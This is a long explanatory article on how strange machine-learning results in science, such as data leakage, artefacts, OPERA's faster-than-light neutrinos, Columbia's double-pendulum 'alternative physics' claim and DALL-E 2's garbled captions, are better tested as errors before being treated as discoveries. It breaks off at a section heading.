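# When strange machine-learning results in science are treated as mysteries instead of errors

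## What counts as a strange result, and why error is the first explanation to test

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs, or models, by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Scientists use these models to read medical scans, assign functions to proteins, and look for new particles and for patterns in pure mathematics. Sometimes a model gives an anomalous result, which is an output that differs from what we would expect given established knowledge or the model's purpose. Examples include a garbled word in a generated picture, a chemical reaction attributed to an organism that cannot carry it out, and a prediction more accurate than the input seems to allow.

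Papers and news reports have presented some of these outputs as unexplained phenomena and others as discoveries, when a failed model, a data error or a faulty test was the more likely cause. It is also a mistake to dismiss a surprising output merely because a machine produced it, since AI systems have produced proved results in mathematics.

### How a model learns and how researchers test it

Suppose a laboratory wants a model that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. It collects 10,000 photographs, and a plant pathologist examines every leaf. The pathologist's verdicts are the ground truth, the independently established correct answers against which the laboratory scores the model. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes training as needing a loss function, which measures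 the gap between the model's prediction and the ground truth, and an optimisation method, which searches for values for the adjustable numbers that make the gap small.

In a neural network, the adjustable numbers are arranged in layers, and each layer turns the photograph into a new list of numbers. The numbers in the middle lists are called latent variables. They summarise the input, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. One might track how brown the leaf is, while another might track something botanists have no word for.

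A large network can memorise its examples, so a good score on the training photographs proves little. The laboratory therefore keeps 2,000 photographs, called the held-out data, out of training and uses them only to test the model. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of how models in physics go wrong, describes the usual refinement, which is to split the data into three parts. The model trains on the first part, the researchers use the second, the validation part, to see when further training has stopped helping, and they use the third, the test part, only at the end.

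Even a correctly measured score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If nine leaves in ten are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore run a baseline, a simple method on the same task, to see how much of a result requires the complex model. For the leaves, the baseline could be a rule that counts brown pixels. If the rule gets 93% and the network 94%, the network adds very little.

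Held-out data can also mislead. Data leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use, which inflates measured accuracy. If the laboratory photographed every leaf five times and then shuffled the files, pictures of the same leaf will be in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well by recognising leaves from the training set. A confounder is a factor associated with both the input and the label that a model can use in place of the cause of interest. If the pathologist photographed diseased leaves on a white bench and healthy ones in the field, the network can succeed by detecting the bench. The held-out photographs will not expose this because they contain the same bench.

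Leakage is a common error. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In their test case, civil war prediction, complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage almost disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

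It is harder to say how much leakage inflates accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) gives a mean accuracy of 95.48% for 14 papers with heavy leakage and 80.16% for five with little. Five papers is a small group, and the two sets surely differ in other ways, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. An implausibly high score is as much an anomalous result as a garbled picture, and *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes leakage as the dominant explanation in the methods literature for such scores on tabular data.

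Two further practices apply once an odd result has turned up. Error analysis means examining individual wrong or odd outputs to find what produced them, for instance by opening the 120 photographs the network got wrong and noticing that 80 are blurred. In a known-answer test, researchers run the method on a problem whose answer they know before they trust it on one whose answer they don't know. Physicists call this a closure test. They generate artificial data from a law they chose and check that the method recovers that law. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues caution that the test is only as good as the assumptions behind the artificial data, and that it falls short where the underlying physics is largely unknown, as in a search for new particles.

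### Failure, artefact or real effect

Suppose the finished network marks 60 leaves as diseased, but the pathologist can find nothing wrong with them. This result has at least three possible interpretations.

A strange result may simply be a failure. Training may have stopped too early, some files may have been corrupt, or someone may have typed the verdicts into the wrong rows. In these cases the output is wrong, and a botanist has nothing to learn from it.

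The result may be an artefact, a pattern that comes from the instrument, the data processing or the model rather than the thing under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes an experimental artefact as a result due to the particular experimental arrangement. If all 60 leaves lay on the white bench, the marks are wrong as a description of the plants. But they are systematic and will reappear on every rerun, and a researcher can learn from them how the photographs were made and what the network relies on.

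The effect may also be real. Suppose the 60 leaves turn brown a week later, and it turns out that the network had responded to a faint discolouration the pathologist missed.

The list of 60 leaves looks the same in every case. Somebody has to go and check the bench, or wait a week.

Whether a pattern is an artefact or a result also depends on the question. Someone studying how laboratories take photographs would count the bench pattern as the finding. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how Dan-Cohen, a researcher there, looked for a standard definition of "artifact" in the philosophy of science and found none. Dan-Cohen and the philosopher Carl Craver set out to write a quick paper supplying one, which proved much harder than they had expected.

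The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes the most developed case for taking artefacts seriously in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He starts from pictures altered so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network changes its answer, from "panda" to "gibbon" in the best-known case. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network only on altered pictures, with labels that a person would call wrong, and it went on to classify ordinary pictures correctly. The invisible details must have carried information about what the pictures showed, which makes it hard to maintain the obvious explanation that the first network was responding to noise.

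Buckner allows that a network may detect something real that people cannot, and writes of features open only to "alien" perception. Many birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and the extra contrasts they see in a mate's plumage are real. But Buckner insists that the features could instead be distinctive artefacts of deep learning. Such artefacts can help with prediction but still hinder the development of a theory.

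One of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. When an engineer approximates a signal that contains a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number of them removes it. Engineers who know what causes the overshoot can use it to locate the jump reliably and ignore it when measuring the signal's height. Without that knowledge, they may report it as a real spike in the signal.

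The argument gives some support to people who do not want to discard strange outputs, but less to people who want to leave them unexplained. Predictive success does not show whether a pattern comes from the world or from the network. Buckner asks for a systematic theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce, which means tracing each odd pattern to its source.

### "Discovery or fluke?"

Physicists have faced this problem for longer than most. In August 2026, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues discussed it as misspecification. A model is misspecified if no setting of its adjustable numbers matches the process that generates the data, including its causes. By this strict definition, a model can pass every available test and still be wrong, because it can reproduce the right observations through the wrong mechanism.

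Misspecification can point to a discovery. In 1998 two teams measuring how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up, because their model of the cosmos lacked a term it needed. Misspecification can equally be contamination from a poorly described detector or a flawed simulation. Before physicists accepted the 1998 result, the teams and their critics checked for dust, calibration errors, selection bias and every other mundane cause they could think of.

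The first of two steps in the review's passage "Discovery or fluke?" is to check whether the anomaly is a chance fluctuation. Particle physicists express how unlikely such a fluctuation would be in sigmas. By convention, a discovery requires five sigma, which means that background alone would produce a deviation at least that large about three times in ten million. Weaker signals have a poor record. Claims of a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks, reached 4.6 sigma in 2003 and failed to replicate. An excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider reached 3.9 sigma in 2015 and disappeared with more data.

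A high sigma can show that a signal is unlikely to be chance, but not what caused it. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal came from dust in our own galaxy. More data of the same kind would not have made the signal go away, because the dust was really there.

Chance alone produces more anomalies than people might expect, because researchers look in so many places. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) cite a 1968 estimate that physicists, who looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma fluctuation has a chance of about 1 in 32,000, so several should have appeared each year by chance. They also retell a story about a program called GAME, which hid a physicist's real histogram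 among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first physicist to play picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

Machine learning makes it harder to count the places searched. A flexible model fitted to a whole dataset can pick up a fluctuation anywhere in it, and there is no record of which places were checked. Grosso and colleagues therefore treat automated anomaly detection as screening, in which an interesting hit leads to a targeted search on independent data, with the hypothesis stated beforehand.

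### Neutrinos that arrived too early

The OPERA experiment shows how a careful team can be wrong, and it is a clean example because it involved no claim about machine learning. OPERA timed neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, as they travelled 730 kilometres through the Earth's crust from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The stated uncertainties were 6.9 nanoseconds from statistics and 7.4 from the apparatus, so the effect was about six times their combined size, above the five-sigma threshold.

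The team had spent months looking for an instrumental cause, found none, and asked other physicists to look. In November 2011 it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN. About 20 neutrinos arrived, and they were early again. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the repeat ruled out one possible source of error, the timing of the protons that produce the beam. However, the repeat used the same timing chain under the mountain, so it could not rule out an error there.

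From December 2011 the OPERA team re-measured the delay in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal down to the detector. It was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007 because a cable was not properly connected. Less light reached the receiver, so the electronics triggered late and the underground clock ran behind, giving every neutrino too early a time stamp. A second fault, an oscillator running slightly fast, pushed the time stamps the other way. Adam and colleagues dated the bad connection using cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The particles' relative timing shifted suddenly in August 2008 and again in December 2011, when a technical intervention restored the connection.

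ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain with its own timing system, had measured seven neutrinos from the 2011 beam, all travelling at speeds consistent with that of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that in May 2012 OPERA, with its timing repaired, measured a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time, well within its uncertainty. Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's research director, said the result was "what we all expected deep down".

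Sample size mattered little. A measurement of seven neutrinos was right where OPERA's measurement of more than 15,000 was wrong, because the smaller one did not rely on OPERA's cable.

### How likely is it that an anomaly is real?

What physicists expected deep down can be put into numbers. All the figures in the following calculation are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 research projects that use machine learning, ten contain a new effect, and eight of those ten show an anomaly. The other 990 contain nothing new, but 20% of them (198) show an anomaly because of some error, whether failure, artefact or chance. Eight of the 206 anomalies come from a new effect, so a researcher who finds an anomaly and knows nothing else about it should put the chance that it is real at about 4%.

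The researcher now reruns the analysis on the same data. Suppose 95% of real effects and 30% of errors survive the rerun, which catches bugs and unlucky random starts but not confounders. The researcher then tests the surviving results on independent data. Suppose 95% of real effects but only 5% of errors pass this test.

| Stage | Real effects left | Errors left | Chance that the anomaly is real |
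|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly observed | 8 | 198 | about 4% |
| After a rerun on the same data | 7.6 | 59.4 | about 11% |
| After a test on independent data | 7.2 | 3.0 | about 71% |

The rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a test = odds before it × (share of real effects that pass ÷ share of errors that pass)

The rerun multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 95/30, or a little over 3, and the independent test multiplies them by 95/5, or 19. The same share of real effects passes both tests, so the difference comes entirely from how many errors pass. OPERA's repeat in November 2011 was closer to the rerun, and ICARUS was closer to the independent test.

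The 71% figure is correct only if errors that survived the rerun are no more likely than other errors to pass the second test. They will be more likely to pass if the new leaf photographs come from the same white bench. If 30% of the surviving errors pass the second test instead of 5%, the final figure drops from 71% to about 29%.

The starting chance is an even weaker basis for presuming error. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 projects contain a real effect, and that 80% of those 200 show an anomaly, which gives 160 real anomalies. Among the other 800 projects, errors at the old rate of 20% produce another 160. The starting chance is now 50%, so a mistake is no more likely than a real effect. The error rate matters as much. If only ten projects contain a real effect, as before, but careful methods cut false anomalies from 20% to 1%, the starting chance rises from 4% to about 45%.

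Nobody has measured these quantities for science at large, and they differ between fields. On the list that Princeton University hosts, one review of legal prediction found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Those shares can't replace the 20% in the calculation, because the reviewers chose their papers in different ways and a flawed paper need not contain a strange result. But they differ so widely that a single figure is unlikely to hold for every field.

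Particle physicists already adjust informally for how likely a claim was to begin with. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) objects to using one threshold for every claim and suggests a graded scale, meant to provoke discussion rather than set rules. Lyons would accept three sigma for the production of single top quarks, which the accepted theory predicted, but would want more than eight for neutrinos faster than light. OPERA's six-sigma report of such neutrinos would have fallen short.

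The case for testing error first is therefore strong where real surprises are rare and the method often goes wrong, but much weaker where a field has many undiscovered effects or its methods rarely fail. Even if a result starts with a 50% chance of being real, the tests are worth running, because passing the same rerun and the same independent test would raise that chance to about 98%.

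## The double pendulum and the claim of "alternative physics"

In July 2022 engineers at Columbia University reported that a program had estimated, from video alone, how many variables it takes to describe a swinging double pendulum. Its estimate was 4.7, whereas physicists use four. The university's engineering school announced the work under the headline "Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics" (Columbia Engineering, 2022).

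The work produced two anomalous results. The count was not a whole number, and the researchers could not match two of the program's variables to any known physical quantity.

### Why a double pendulum has four state variables

A double pendulum is a rod hanging from a pivot with a second rod hanging from its free end. Two numbers, the angle of each rod from the vertical, are enough to redraw a photograph of it. To predict what it will do next, we also need each rod's angular velocity (how many degrees it turns per second, and in which direction), because a pendulum passing through its lowest point at speed looks the same in a photograph as one at rest.

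These four numbers are the pendulum's state variables, meaning that together they determine its future motion and none is redundant. Physicists picture them as the axes of a phase space, in which each point is one possible state. In *Double Pendulum*, Clark, Blumoff and colleagues describe the pendulum's chaotic motion as taking place in a four-dimensional phase space.

The Columbia team also studied an elastic double pendulum, in which a spring replaces the upper rod. Because the spring can stretch, this system has two more variables, the stretch and its rate of change, for a total of six.

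### How the program counted

The journal article is *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022). Its last author, Hod Lipson, directs Columbia's Creative Machines Lab. The team had posted a preprint seven months earlier, titled *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021).

The team filmed a real double pendulum with a phone, trimmed 100 videos to 11 seconds each and set 20 aside for testing. They shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gave 49,152 numbers that the program had to reduce to four.

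A first neural network takes two consecutive frames, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. It compresses them into a list of latent variables, 64 or 8,192 numbers long, and uses the list to predict the frames that follow. Shortening the list until the predictions fail wouldn't give the number of state variables, because the pictures deteriorate before the list is as short as it should be, as Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) recall in a follow-up, *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*.

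The team therefore treated each pair of frames as one point in a space with, say, 64 axes. If the pendulum can vary in only four independent ways, the points should lie on a four-dimensional surface in that space, much as the points along a tangled string lie on a one-dimensional curve in a three-dimensional room. The dimension of the surface is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published a way to estimate intrinsic dimension in 2004. It depends on how fast neighbours accumulate as we move away from a point. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 16 in four dimensions. The higher the dimension, the more the neighbours crowd towards the outer edge of the search region. For a given point, let T₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, T₂ the distance to the next, and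 so on up to the kth. The estimate at that point is

dimension = (k − 1) ÷ [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

and the program averages the estimates over many points. When points fill d dimensions evenly, each logarithm is 1/d on average, so with enough neighbours the formula returns roughly d.

A second network then compresses the latent list to the estimated number of variables, rounded to a whole number. Chen and colleagues call the results neural state variables.

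### Why the answer was not a whole number

Suppose a point has five neighbours at distances 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.93 and 1.00 (invented figures). The four logarithms add up to 1.034, and 4 divided by 1.034 is 3.87. If the nearest neighbour is at 0.70 instead, the result is 4.55. Because the formula uses measured distances, it will give a whole number only by chance.

Averaging over thousands of points removes most of this scatter but leaves the systematic errors. The nearest neighbours in a real dataset are some distance apart, and over that distance the surface may bend, thin out or end. The edges of the surface tend to lower the estimate, while noise in the pictures tends to raise it by scattering points off the surface in every direction. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, tested estimators of this kind on artificial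 data with a known dimension and found that they became much less accurate once noise was added.

In the preprint's appendix, Chen and colleagues estimate 4.71 for the double pendulum, with a stated uncertainty of 0.03, and 5.34 for the elastic one, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The correct value for the double pendulum is 4, so that estimate is off by 0.71, more than 20 times its stated uncertainty. It was precise but wrong, like OPERA's arrival time for neutrinos, and repeating the procedure would have given much the same figure.

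The method was more accurate on simpler systems. It estimated 2.05 state variables for a simulated single pendulum and 2.16 and 2.19 for two other simulations, all with a true value of 2. For a swing stick, a desk ornament with two rotating rods and four state variables, it estimated 4.89. The estimates were too high for both systems that the team filmed and too low for the simulated elastic pendulum. This is consistent with camera noise inflating the estimates, but two filmed systems are too few to tell.

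The results also depended on the choice of formula. The team ran four other estimators on the same latent variables, and the five estimates for the double pendulum ranged from 3.33 to 5.00. Only one, 3.63, rounds to the correct value of four, and none of the five estimates for the elastic pendulum rounds to the correct value of six. In the appendix, the team calls Levina and Bickel's method robust and accurate across all six systems with known values, but nobody could have picked it as the best of the five without knowing those values.

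### Could 4.7 be a fractal dimension?

A fractional count has a more exciting reading as the dimension of a fractal, a set with structure at every scale whose dimension need not be a whole number. Some chaotic systems settle onto fractals, and the double pendulum is a textbook chaotic system.

This reading fails for both pendulums, for slightly different reasons. The double pendulum that gave 4.71 was a physical object with friction in its bearings. Chen and colleagues trimmed the ends of the videos partly because the pendulum had lost energy by then and become more predictable. With friction and no motor, it eventually hangs still, so the set it settles onto is a single point. In any case, a fractal inside a four-dimensional phase space can't have a dimension above four.

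The elastic pendulum was a simulation, and its equations contain no friction. A frictionless system never settles onto a smaller set, because its motion preserves volume in phase space. Conservation of energy confines any single run to a five-dimensional surface, but the team simulated 1,200 runs from random starting positions and speeds, with many different energies. Together those runs spread through all six dimensions, so the 0.66 shortfall in the estimate of 5.34 is an estimation error.

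### Rounding to the nearest even number

Ordinary rounding wrongly turns both 4.71 and 5.34 into 5. The preprint instead rounds to the nearest even integer, which gives 4 and 6. The justification is that in mechanics every position has a corresponding velocity, so state variables come in pairs.

Lipson told Columbia Engineering that the answer of 4.7 was impressive because the program had only raw footage and no knowledge of physics or geometry. That is a fair description of the network, but the researchers used their own knowledge of physics to get from 4.71 to 4. The physics is sound for pendulums, but the rule is loose, since it turns any estimate between 3 and 5 into a 4.

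The even rule also doesn't hold for every system. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (Huang, Cho and Chen, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, examined a simulated flow of fluid past a cylinder. It estimated the system's dimension at 2.52 and rounded to the nearest integer to get three variables, a result that agrees with earlier mathematical work but that the even rule could not have produced.

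### "Close enough"

The press release disclosed the discrepancy and quoted Lipson as saying, "We thought this answer was close enough." It then gave results for systems with no accepted answer. The program returned 8 variables for an air dancer (a fabric figure that flails above a fan), 8 for a lava lamp, and 24 for flames in a fireplace video. An article carried by Columbia Engineering described the program as correct to within one variable on known systems. It gave the example of the single pendulum's 2.05, the most accurate of the six estimates.

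The physicist Tom Hartsfield objected in a September 2022 Big Think article, *No, AI did not discover a new type of physics*. In the supplementary material he found unrounded estimates of 4.71 and 5.34 variables for the two pendulums, neither of which rounds to the right answer. The estimates for the lava lamp and the fire were 7.89 and 24.70. He pointed out that students work out the number of variables for both pendulums in undergraduate courses, and argued that a program that gets such easy cases wrong gives us no reason to believe its answers for harder ones.

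Hartsfield misidentified the double pendulum's four variables. He wrote that it needs two variables, the angles, or four in Cartesian (x and y) coordinates. Changing coordinates does not add variables, because the rods have fixed lengths and only two of the four Cartesian coordinates can vary independently. The four state variables are the two angles and their angular velocities. He also described the elastic pendulum as having two springs, when it has one. Mind Matters' sceptical *AI, It Turns Out, Is Not Currently a Very Good Physicist* repeated both errors. They do not affect his main point, because the totals of four variables for the double pendulum and six for the elastic pendulum are still right.

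He is asking for a known-answer test, and he is mostly right. His argument is a little too sweeping, since the program came close on all three systems with two state variables, and it would be reasonable to trust it on another system that simple. But fire lies far outside the tested range. The method's error was at most 0.19 for systems with two variables and between 0.66 and 0.89 for those with four or six. Its estimates were too high in some cases and too low in others, so there is no correction to apply.

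The amount of data needed also rises quickly with the dimension. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 16 times as many points in four dimensions and about 27 million times as many in 24.7. The fire video ran for an hour at 24 frames a second, or about 86,000 frames, so the "nearest neighbours" in the formula can't have been near in any useful sense.

### Variables that changed at every restart

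The stronger claim for alternative physics rested on the variables. Two of the four seemed to correspond loosely to the angles of the rods. The other two "remain a mystery", according to the release. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, said the team had tried to correlate them with angular and linear velocities, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched well. The team was confident in the set because the predictions were good, but Chen said "we don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking."

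The release also reported that restarting the program gave different variables each time, but always the same number of them. It concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe and that ours may not be the best.

The claim draws on a correct mathematical point, that state variables are not unique. If the angle and angular velocity of a single pendulum determine its future, so do their sum and difference (in suitable units), because we can recover the original pair from the new one. Any one-to-one recoding works equally well, and there are infinitely many. Zhang and colleagues give kinetic and potential energy as another example, but that pair is not quite enough, since it doesn't show which side of the vertical the pendulum is on or which way it is moving.

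But the mystery is less interesting because the variables changed from one restart to the next. The second network was trained to compress the latent list and restore it accurately. The training didn't favour any one of the recodings that do this, so the random starting numbers determined which one each restart produced. It is hard to describe variables that vanish at the next restart as a rival physics. The claim would have been much stronger if the same unfamiliar variables had kept coming back, or if the pendulum's equations had been simpler when written in them.

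Boris Kramer, an engineer at the University of California San Diego, gave a calmer assessment in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published in the same journal on the day the article appeared. He welcomed the method as help with a difficult problem, but noted that the variables were not unique, had no units and might not be physical variables, and that an expert would still have to interpret them.

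### How good were the predictions?

Chen's confidence rested on the model's predictions, which the team did compare with two baselines. One copied the existing frames as its forecast. The other, linear extrapolation, assumed each rod would keep turning at its current speed. The average errors for the double pendulum were as follows.

| Method | Upper angle (degrees) | Lower angle (degrees) | Upper velocity (degrees/s) | Lower velocity (degrees/s) | Energy (joules) |
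|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 8.29 | 17.96 | 112 | 171 | 0.06 |
| Linear extrapolation | 2.39 | 3.12 | 112 | 171 | 0.08 |
| First network | 0.89 | 1.55 | 67 | 114 | 0.06 |

The network clearly beat both baselines on angles and velocities. It only tied with copying on energy, and copying did better for the single pendulum, with an error of 0.10 joules against the network's 0.15.

However, these figures come from the first network, which had a long list of latent variables. They show that the video contained enough information to predict the motion, but they reveal little about the four variables that the second network produced.

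The preprint reports a more direct test, in which the team trained a model to estimate the physical quantities from the four variables. It recovered the angles to within about 10 degrees and the angular velocities to within 88 and 127 degrees per second. At 60 frames a second, those velocity errors amount to misjudging how far a rod turned between frames by only about 1.5 and 2 degrees. The angle errors are more telling because they are several times larger than the first network's forecasting errors. Either the compression lost some information or it left it in a form that was hard to read.

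The four variables helped stabilize long forecasts. Small errors can push a long list of latent variables into a combination that matches no possible state of the pendulum, and the predicted images then stop showing a plausible pendulum. Passing the forecast through only the four variables every few steps prevented this. That is evidence that the compression preserved much of the pendulum's state, but not that it had found the natural variables. A model can forecast well and still get the physics wrong. One orbit model, for example, predicted well but implied a false law of force.

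### Later counts

Zhang and colleagues, again including Lipson, first posted their follow-up in 2024 and presented it at a machine-learning workshop in 2026. Their network, TIDE, has a similar two-stage design but adds a penalty for variables that change abruptly. The penalty covers the change in each variable from one moment to the next, the change in that change, and so on up to the fourth order. The team reasoned that a physical quantity such as a rod's position does not jump between frames, so a good variable should not either.

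They also reran the original method. The table compares their results with the first estimates and with those of Huang and colleagues, who used a real pendulum with the same specifications as the one from 2022.

| System | Accepted number | Chen and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Original method, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
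| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 4.39 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | – | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | – | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer | unknown | 8 (rounded) | – | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 7.89 | – | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | unknown | 24.70 | – | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The rerun damages the original claim more than TIDE's success does. The release had said that the number of variables stayed the same at each restart, which was true within one team's setup. When Zhang and colleagues followed the same recipe, with a latent list of 64 numbers, the estimate for the double pendulum went from 0.71 too high to 0.48 too low. The estimate for the elastic pendulum fell to 4.46, which the even-number rule would round to 4. The count for flames, originally 24, dropped by more than half, though a rerun of the same method should have reproduced it if it were a fact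 about fire.

It isn't clear what produced TIDE's impressive estimates of 4.02 and 6.00. Zhang and colleagues credit the penalty on jumps, but they changed the estimator at the same time, from Levina and Bickel's formula to DANCo, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as the distances. They knew the right answers throughout, and they chose the penalty's settings because those settings gave meaningful variables. For systems with an accepted count, they gave the second network that count instead of their own estimate.

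So the 8.01 for flames deserves some caution, even with a stated uncertainty of 0.01, because the original 4.71 had a small uncertainty too. At most, we can say that both methods now give about five for the lava lamp and that neither gives a value near 24 for the flames.

Gulati and colleagues searched the same pendulum videos for the smallest number of variables that preserves what two past frames reveal about two future ones, without requiring a network to redraw the picture. They recovered 2 variables for the single pendulum and 4 for the double pendulum from as few as a hundred samples, and they call the earlier approach brittle. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, explains that redrawing can mislead because a network that has to reproduce an image must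 keep everything visible in it, including details irrelevant to the motion.

### Was the information there but scrambled?

If the original variables were merely a bad recoding of the familiar ones, the mystery has an ordinary explanation. The recoding would be like a street map cut into squares and glued back together in random order. The map still shows every street, and anyone with the cutting plan can find an address, but a short walk can jump from one corner of the sheet to another, and no simple rule connects position on the paper to position in the city.

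Zhang and colleagues report two results that seem to fit this picture. They searched for formulas expressing the program's variables in terms of the physicists' variables. For the double pendulum, the formulas had an average squared error of 0.007 for TIDE's variables and 0.26 for the original method's variables, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that no combination of elementary functions captured the original method's variables. Yet the two sets had almost the same mutual information with the physicists' variables, 1.39 for TIDE and 1.35 for the original method. Mutual information measures how much knowing one set of quantities reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two sets are unrelated, and a one-to-one recoding, however complicated, leaves it unchanged.

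Both results are weaker than they look. The formula search allowed only sines, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Formulas built from these are continuous and can't fit a variable that jumps, so the failure to find a fit shows little beyond the fact that the original variables jumped.

The mutual information figures have a different weakness. For the single pendulum, the original variables scored 0.48 against TIDE's 0.68. The gap could mean that the original variables had lost information, or it could come from the estimation method, which replaces each data point with a smooth bump and so blurs neighbouring squares of the scrambled map together. The double pendulum's scores look too low for both sets of variables. Knowing an angle to within 10 degrees either way, when it could lie anywhere on the circle, gives about 2.9 units of information on the natural-logarithm scale. A real pendulum's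 angles are not evenly spread, which lowers that figure, but a double pendulum has two angles, which raises it. A score of 1.35 probably leaves out much of what the variables contain, so the two sets' scores can agree by chance.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence. They kept the original design for the first network and trained the second network both with and without a smoothness constraint. The constraint penalises large jumps between successive states, and a further term prevents the network from reducing the penalty by mapping every state to a single point. The variables made frequent large jumps without the constraint and followed smooth paths with it. The two versions redrew the images about equally well and gave similarly accurate long forecasts. If the jumpy variables had been missing much of the pendulum's state, the images redrawn from them should have been worse.

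Scrambling is therefore the best explanation of the mysterious variables, though some doubt remains about how completely they captured the angular velocities. TIDE's published formulas for the double pendulum, which omit very small coefficients, leave the same doubt because the two angular velocities appear in them almost entirely as a difference. We can't recover both velocities from their difference alone, so if the variables contain the full state, part of it must be in the small remainder that the formulas don't capture.

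Smooth variables also let researchers answer questions that they could not answer with the original ones. For the simulated single pendulum, Martini and colleagues obtained a ring-shaped map in which position around the ring corresponds to the angle and distance from the centre corresponds to the angular velocity. This map is the familiar phase space up to a rotation and a reflection, and their method produced it without labels.

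Huang and colleagues used their variables to calculate physical properties. They searched for the states in which nothing changes and found the pendulums hanging straight down. They then used the motion near those states to estimate how fast each system oscillates after a small push. For the single pendulum they got 5.16 radians per second, where the standard equation gives 5.43. For the real double pendulum, which has two such frequencies, they got 6.9 and 16.1, where the calculated values are 6.4 and 14.0. They describe their conclusions about long-term behaviour as suggestive until someone confirms them analytically.

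## DALL-E 2's garbled captions and the claim of a hidden vocabulary

DALL-E 2 was an OpenAI program that drew pictures from written prompts. When it was released in April 2022, it could draw a convincing teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but it couldn't spell. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* noted that signs that should have read "deep learning" came out as "Deinp Lerpt" and "Diep Deep". At the end of May, two researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported that such gibberish was not random. When they used some of it as a prompt, DALL-E 2 kept drawing the same kind of thing.

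A few of DALL-E 2's strange strings were stable, unlike the pendulum program's mysterious variables, which changed at every restart. This makes the claim of a hidden vocabulary harder to dismiss.

### Why DALL-E 2 could not spell

DALL-E 2 split each prompt into tokens, which are fragments of text from a fixed list. Engineers build the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, adding each joined pair to the list. After tens of thousands of repetitions, a common word such as "bird" has its own token, while a rare or invented word still breaks into several pieces. The network receives each token as a code number, which doesn't show the letters in the token.

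The tokens then went to CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained on captioned images. One network converts text into a list of numbers and the other does the same for pictures. They were trained to give similar lists for a caption and its picture. DALL-E 2 generated a picture to fit the list that CLIP produced from the prompt.

OpenAI's paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), suggested that DALL-E 2 spelled badly partly because CLIP's embeddings might not record spelling precisely. The captions were also split into tokens, which hid the spelling of words from the model, so it had to see each token written out in training pictures to learn to write it.

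### Feeding the gibberish back

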